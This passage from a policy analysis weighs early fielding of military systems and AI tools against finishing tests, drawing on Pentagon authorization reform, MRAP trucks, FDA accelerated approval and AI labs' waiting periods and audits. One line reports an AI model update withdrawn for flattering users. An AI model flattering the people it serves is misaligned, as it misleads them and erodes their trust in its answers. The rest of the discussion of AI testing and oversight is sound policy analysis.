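Congress also tried to add testing capacity through the fiscal 2026 defense authorization law, which provided for a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate AI and a subcommittee to oversee it. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that by August the Pentagon had missed all three deadlines. The House passed the next year's bill 216 to 212 in July, but the Senate voted against taking up its own version. In mid-September the two chambers still had to agree on a text, according to POGO (2026).

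### The case for removing barriers

Supporters of faster approvals argue that delay can also kill people. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that faulty software had caused civilian deaths. The repairs existed but were "sitting on the shelf waiting to go through the ATO [authorization to operate] process". An authorizing official who keeps a risky program off the network may feel that nothing bad has happened, even while people in the field depend on something worse.

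Much of the wait for authorization has little to do with finding security flaws. Carroll cites a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, in which authorization took up to 36 months. More than half were delayed because people couldn't get credentials or access to an online portal. Officials have also marked blank templates as sensitive, and the Air Force has had more than two dozen authorizing officials with different procedures. Removing these obstacles would reduce safety little, if at all. But Carroll found no reliable baseline for how long authorizations take, so the worst cases may not be typical.

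In his January speech, Hegseth also accused the department of running a "peacetime science fair" while its potential adversaries prepared for war. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that he described slow testing and authorization as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". On this view, commanders who wait for a perfect system may have to fight with obsolete technology.

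Developers can also learn things from early use that they can't learn on a test range. The strategy calls for gathering users' feedback within days and updating software faster than an enemy can adapt. This suits systems whose faults are visible and easy to reverse. Supporters can also point out that the board has no power over the checks Congress wrote into law, so lawmakers can still require the tests they consider essential.

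### Where critics disagree

Two policy researchers, Kane and the Future of Life Institute's Chaudhry, agree that the Pentagon needed to remove many of its internal barriers, but they argue that the department "cannot waive its way out of a capacity problem". Waiving a rule can end a wait for a signature but can't supply engineers who know how to test a language model.

The shortage was severe in the office that is supposed to promote responsible military AI, which had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Kane and Chaudhry add that the Pentagon relies heavily on benchmarks from the companies that sell the models. The new strategy also directs officials to buy AI for "any lawful use", which removes some of the limits developers place on their products. The military then has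 to judge for itself whether a model is good enough for each task.

They write that the presidential memorandum requires agencies to deploy new models within a month, but the 30-day target comes from Hegseth's strategy. They are right that the memorandum names no office to carry out the evaluations.

Kane and Chaudhry's most useful proposal is for the Pentagon to give fast-changing models provisional security approval and monitor them continuously, but keep an independent test of whether each model does its job. They cite 2024 evaluations by an Army corps in which Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures may be out of date, but a network security review would not have measured accuracy.

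Carroll wants faster authorization too, but she rejects an earlier proposal from the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers, to skip security checks before approval. She argues that fining the contractor can't undo the damage once an untested system has exposed sensitive data. She would keep a short list of essential security measures, publish it, and use automated attacks to look for weaknesses throughout a system's life.

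The evidence for cutting authorization paperwork is fairly good, but it doesn't support cutting operational tests in the same way. In the earlier counts of delayed weapon programs, faults found in testing contributed to far more delays than problems running the tests did. Hegseth's list of blockers includes both paperwork and tests, although removing a performance test has very different consequences from removing a duplicate form.

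Longer testing doesn't always help either. Kane and Chaudhry cite the Patriot air defense batteries that shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew, to argue that a newer and less predictable system deserves more caution. But Patriot already had decades of testing, and its operators had learned to trust its automatic mode. Longer testing would have helped only if it had included the conditions in which that trust was misplaced.

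The Pentagon has defended the cut to DOT&E as part of rebuilding the military and making it more efficient. It gave GAO only technical comments on the review of the cut. After an inquiry from Congress, DOT&E began analyzing whether its staff matched its workload, and was still doing so in June 2026.

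## When is it right to field early, and on what conditions?

Fielding a system before testers have finished testing it can be right if waiting would do more harm than the faults they would find. Delay can also kill people, as supporters of faster approvals argue. But a risk worth taking for a year may not be worth taking for five, so a lot depends on whether anyone finishes the tests after the system is fielded.

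### The trucks that the Pentagon bought while testing them

The best US example of justified haste is probably the mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicle (MRAP), a heavy truck built to protect its crew from roadside bombs. *Defense Acquisitions* (Sullivan, 2009), a GAO official's testimony to Congress, reports that in July 2008 such bombs caused about 75% of casualties in combat operations in Iraq and Afghanistan. The timeline below comes from the same testimony.

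| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2005 | Marine commanders urgently request better-armored vehicles, and the Marine Corps decides on Humvees with extra armor |
| November 2006 | After further requests, the Marine Corps orders the first 144 MRAPs |
| February 2007 | Production begins |
| March 2007 | Tests of armor and driving begin |
| October 2007 | The vehicles reach initial operational capability |
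| June 2008 | Testing ends, with 9,946 vehicles built |
| July 2009 | 13,848 vehicles are in service in the two wars |

Testing caused little of the wait. Roughly 33 months passed between the first request and initial capability, including 21 before the Marine Corps signed a contract. If the Pentagon had held the vehicles back until testing ended, troops would have waited about eight months more.

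The Pentagon began with the most important test, ordering four mine-resistant vehicles from each of nine manufacturers to test the armor. One manufacturer could not deliver in time and another's vehicles fell short of the minimum requirements, so the Marine Corps ended both contracts. Program officials said that later orders depended on progressively harder tests. The last phase covered stronger bombs, 12,000 miles of driving and decontamination after a chemical attack. Even so, the Pentagon ordered thousands of vehicles before operational testing began and thousands more before it ended. *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicles*, the Pentagon test office's entry for fiscal 2008, confirms that troops already had most of the vehicles in the year testing finished.

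The tests and early use revealed faults. Evaluators judged all the vehicles survivable, but effective and suitable only with limitations, including their weight and the crew's restricted view. The Pentagon had to change some designs, repair finished vehicles and tell soldiers to use some of them differently. The vehicles also handled poorly off-road, so the Pentagon bought another version for Afghanistan.

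Sullivan credits much of the program's success to proven technology and simple requirements. Other programs could copy those, but they could not all have its nearly unlimited money or its status as the Pentagon's top priority. Relying on proven technology is also harder with an AI tool, because a model that works on one sensor's reports may fail on another's.

### How many lives did the vehicles save?

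The Pentagon once estimated that MRAPs had saved as many as 40,000 lives. In 2012 a senior official called that figure overstated, and the department released a new estimate of more than 2,000, which covered only Afghanistan (*Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs*). Ashton Carter, then a senior Pentagon official, claimed that troops were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion in an MRAP than in a Humvee (Breaking Defense, 2012).

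The economists Rohlfs and Sullivan dispute that the vehicles did much good. (This Sullivan is not the GAO official.) In *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles* (2013), they defend their study of how deaths in Army units changed as the units received different vehicles. They found that replacing light vehicles with medium-armored ones reduced deaths in infantry units, but replacing medium-armored vehicles with heavily armored ones did not reduce deaths appreciably.

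Rohlfs and Sullivan accept that a soldier is safer in a heavy vehicle when a bomb goes off, but they object to counting survivors per attack because people change their behavior. Insurgents may attack soldiers on foot instead, and soldiers in a safer truck may take more risks. Armored and cavalry units with the new trucks also made less use of tanks and other vehicles with more firepower.

Their data covered about a fifth of Army units in one theater and no Marines, and they had to estimate how many vehicles each unit had. The Pentagon replied that classified data proved the vehicles were safe. Robert Gates, the defense secretary who had made MRAPs the top priority, said nobody could determine how many lives they had saved, but he was sure it was thousands.

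The Pentagon had spent $45 billion on MRAPs by 2012. At the economists' threshold of $7.5 million per life saved, the vehicles would have needed to save 6,000 lives to be worth the money, not counting the injuries they prevented. The public figures are too uncertain to determine whether MRAPs saved that many.

The decision to field early still looks reasonable, because officials in 2007 knew that bombs were killing troops and had test results showing which vehicles protected their crews. Waiting eight months would not have settled the economists' objection, since tests on a range can't show how insurgents will respond.

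### When an early start pays

The headquarters waiting for report-sorting software faces a similar choice on a smaller scale. Suppose the trial version would find 10 important reports a month that tired analysts miss, but would cause them to miss six they would otherwise find. A year of testing and repairs would reduce those six to one. The general can field the tool now and test it during that year, or wait until the tests are complete.

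The gain from fielding it early is

T(b − h1) − qL(h1 − h2)

- T is the number of months gained, here 12.
- b is the monthly benefit, here 10 reports found.
- h1 and h2 are the monthly harm before and after assurance, here six reports buried and then one.
- q is the chance that nobody ever finishes the checks.
- L is the number of months the unrepaired tool then stays in use after the first year, here 60.

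The first part, the gain during the year of early use, is 12 × (10 − 6), or 48 reports. The second part, the expected loss from never getting the better version, is q × 60 × (6 − 1), or 300q. Early fielding is worthwhile only if 48 is more than 300q, so q has to be below 16%.

The unrepaired tool remains better than reading by hand throughout, so the analysts would never see a reason to give it up. The loss is five extra buried reports a month for five years.

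Changing one assumption can change the answer a great deal:

| Change to the example | Early fielding pays if q is below |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| The checks would take three months instead of 12 | 4% |
| The tool buries nine reports a month before repair | 2.5% |
| The general must withdraw an unrepaired tool 12 months after the checks were due | 80% |
| Analysts use the tool for half the reports, chosen at random | 16% |
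| Analysts exclude a troublesome sensor, so b is 8 and h1 is 3 | 50% |

If the checks are short, fielding the system before they are finished gains little. A firm end date does more than any other change in the table to make early use safe.

The formula leaves out several things that could reverse its answer, such as rare disasters, which an average hides. Suppose that each month there is one chance in 1,000 that the tool buries a warning of a major attack, and that this would be as bad as burying 5,000 ordinary reports. That raises the monthly harm by five, to 11, which exceeds the benefit, so early fielding does more harm than good even if the checks are certain to happen. Yet there is about a 99% chance that no such disaster would occur in the first year, and the tool would look fine.

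The formula also adds everyone's gains and losses together. Soldiers in MRAPs got most of the protection and ran most of the risk. But when software helps choose targets, the staff save time while other people may die from its mistakes, so the people who want the tool shouldn't decide how much risk is acceptable.

Another problem is that nobody knows h1 before testing, since measuring it is one purpose of the tests. The error wouldn't matter much if it were equally likely to go either way, but the estimate often comes from people who built the tool or want to use it, and who may guess too low. If they think it buries six reports and it actually buries nine, the highest acceptable q falls from 16% to 2.5%.

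Some of the omitted factors favor fielding early. Early users may find faults that testers would miss, and an organization that waits may never get a finished system. But fielding early can itself raise q, since a general who already has a working tool has less reason to pay for its tests.

### End dates, limits and a way back

Putting an expiry date on an authorization directly reduces L, the time an unrepaired tool can stay in service. Expiry worked for HealthCare.gov's interim security authorization, and the Air Force retired NIPRGPT on a set date. But an official may sign an extension rather than take away a tool people use every day. An expiry date works much better if renewal requires new test results and the tool stops when nobody provides them.

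Limits on users and uses reduce the total harm, but the table shows that halving use at random doesn't strengthen the case for fielding early. A limit should exclude the riskiest uses or the people who can't check the output. It should also be stated as a number, since "limited" can come to cover a very large group, as it did when NIPRGPT's pilot phase reached hundreds of thousands of people. Limits can also hide problems, because a small group may never encounter a rare fault or, as in TSB's pilot, put a full load on the system.

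A fallback makes withdrawal possible. The Army had one in its live-fire exercise with the NGC2 prototype, but TSB did not when its new platform failed. Keeping two systems costs money, and people forget how to use the one they don't need. The headquarters could keep its analysts in practice by having them read every report by hand one day a month, which would also show what the tool had been missing.

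Requiring a named person to accept the risk in writing gives that person a reason to ask questions. This worked fairly well at CMS, where the agency's head attached conditions when signing. It works badly if the person hears only from the project's managers, as the deputy minister responsible for Phoenix did, so the testers should send their findings directly to whoever signs.

### Protecting the tests

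The simplest way to protect testing is a rule that builders can't use the testers' time. Under that rule, if the building stage of the two-year program in the earlier example overran by 3.5 months, either the delivery date would move by that much or the builders would drop some features. CMS did something similar when it froze programming before HealthCare.gov's second enrollment period, but it changed many other things at the same time.

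A protected test period is also safer than giving developers more time, because in Austin's model a little extra slack can lead them to hide delays. But a politician or chief executive who has promised a date can override the rule, so it only helps if the organization is willing to be late.

Testers can save some time by joining a program at the start. They can then ask for data, equipment and access in the contract, before the contractor has a reason to charge extra for them. Air Force testers told GAO that negotiating with a contractor for data and digital models had sometimes taken another year.

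GAO's December 2025 review looked closely at eight weapon programs. Officials in nearly half of them said they had not asked testers for advice while writing the acquisition strategy, the plan for developing and buying the system. Some did not form a test team until the strategy was finished. Navy testers said program managers have little incentive to contact them early, because many prefer to delay testing while they deal with technical problems.

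The Pentagon's rules are partly responsible. Its policy on developmental testing gives testers a role in writing the strategy for software and middle-tier programs but has no similar language for major ones. Testers also depend on the programs for money to buy tools, so a program short of funds can leave them without the tools they need even if it involves them early. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, agreed partly with five and rejected one.

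The review shows that early involvement is uneven, but it doesn't measure how much time early involvement saves. GAO took its standard from the practices of leading companies, which may not face the same security rules or shortages of test ranges. Testers who help plan a program may also become less willing to criticize it, so someone who didn't help plan it should review their conclusions.

In *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2026), two former directors of the Pentagon's test office and a software engineer argue that the military can now field software faster than anyone can assess it objectively. To save time, they want validated evidence from developmental tests to count toward the operational assessment, so that testers don't repeat work. They also favor testing on digital twins, which are software models of real systems,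 because engineers can try many more conditions than on a test range.

They warn that a twin that doesn't match reality will give overly optimistic results, and that simulation can't fully replace real trials. Evidence from early tests can't fully replace later trials either. The developmental tests of the Army's Spider munition, for instance, could not have replaced the trial in which soldiers failed to operate it. Sharing evidence between tests makes sense when both are designed to answer the same question under similar conditions.

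### Deciding in advance when to withdraw

Monitoring is useful only if someone acts on it, and people who depend on a tool will be tempted to explain bad results away. A fixed trigger for suspending the tool makes that harder to do. Suppose the headquarters will accept a 1% error rate. Each week an analyst checks 200 randomly chosen results by hand, and the general suspends the tool if six or more are wrong.

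If the true error rate is 5%, this check has about a 94% chance of catching it in any week. If the rate is an acceptable 1%, the check has a 1.6% chance of raising a false alarm each week, or nearly one a year on average. A suspension should therefore start an investigation rather than end the project. The check would do little to catch an error that happens once in 10,000 reports, however serious it was.

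OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, which shows how quickly a company can act when it controls every copy and the fault is obvious. But the VA's safety reports had no category for AI, so they could not have triggered action on its chat tools. Monitoring is worth adding to testing, but it can't adequately replace testing when the first serious error could kill someone.

### What happened with early drug approvals

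Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration's accelerated approval program has let companies sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign that it probably works, such as a shrinking tumor. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients benefit, for example by living longer. The case for early approval is very strong for people who would die before a full trial ended.

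Some companies have been slow to complete the confirmatory trials required after accelerated approval. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 278 accelerated approvals since the program began. Confirmatory trials were still incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those 104 (34%) had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four of the 35 had trials that were between five and nearly 12 years late.

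These figures show that even a legal duty and a powerful regulator don't ensure that postponed checks happen on time. They don't give a value for q, since an overdue trial may still finish and many of the others were not yet due. Trials run late partly because patients have less reason to join one, and risk getting a placebo, once they can get the drug from a doctor. Similarly, it is hard to compare analysts with and without an AI tool after everyone has started using it.

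A failed trial doesn't immediately remove a drug either. The agency approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023 while the manufacturer contested its withdrawal.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug, and made it quicker to withdraw approval. The trial requirement would suit AI well. An organization that wants to postpone a test could be required to book and pay the testers and choose the comparison group before anyone uses the tool. The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a pill's formula stays the same, while an AI model may change every month. Most organizations that adopt an AI tool also have no outside regulator to enforce the conditions they set for themselves.

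### Waits and audits for AI developers

In late 2026, AI companies and the US government proposed or agreed to some similar conditions for frontier models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also calls for laws on risk assessment, outside testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies. He opposes a general pause because he thinks it is neither feasible nor desirable.

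Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, presents the gap as a sign of the pressure to keep pace with rivals. Amodei called the shorter wait an experiment that might grow longer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days far too short to avert the danger.

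Critics have mostly judged the proposed waiting period by how much it would slow AI down. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate this using an existing model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

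A wait could be more valuable as time for testing. Sixty days include about 43 working days, roughly twice the European testing period, while 14 days include 10. But Anthropic's commitment ends after 14 days regardless of what testers have found, and it covers only research to improve future models, so it doesn't stop employees from using the new model for other work.

Anthropic's other steps depend more on results. It postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, and it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better software for detecting misuse. Some launches slipped as a result, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). In both cases Anthropic let its schedule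 slip to complete safety work, though it alone decides when that work is good enough.

Outside audits could make decisions to field early more credible. In December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed with the White House to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies have until January 31, 2027, to put minimum internal standards in place, so an auditor who starts in December may not yet have a standard to audit against.

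A company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one. To avoid this, Anthropic proposed in June that evaluators be rated and that a system assign them to companies (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). The December commitments require each company to hire an auditor but include no system for assigning one.

Any of these schemes also needs a rule for what happens if the testers run out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a proposal for mandatory testing before release by CAISI, the US government's AI testing center. Under the proposal, the center could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. An understaffed center would then let models through before testing was finished. If the developer had to wait, a slow center could hold up a useful model for months,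 so that rule would work only if Congress paid for enough testers.
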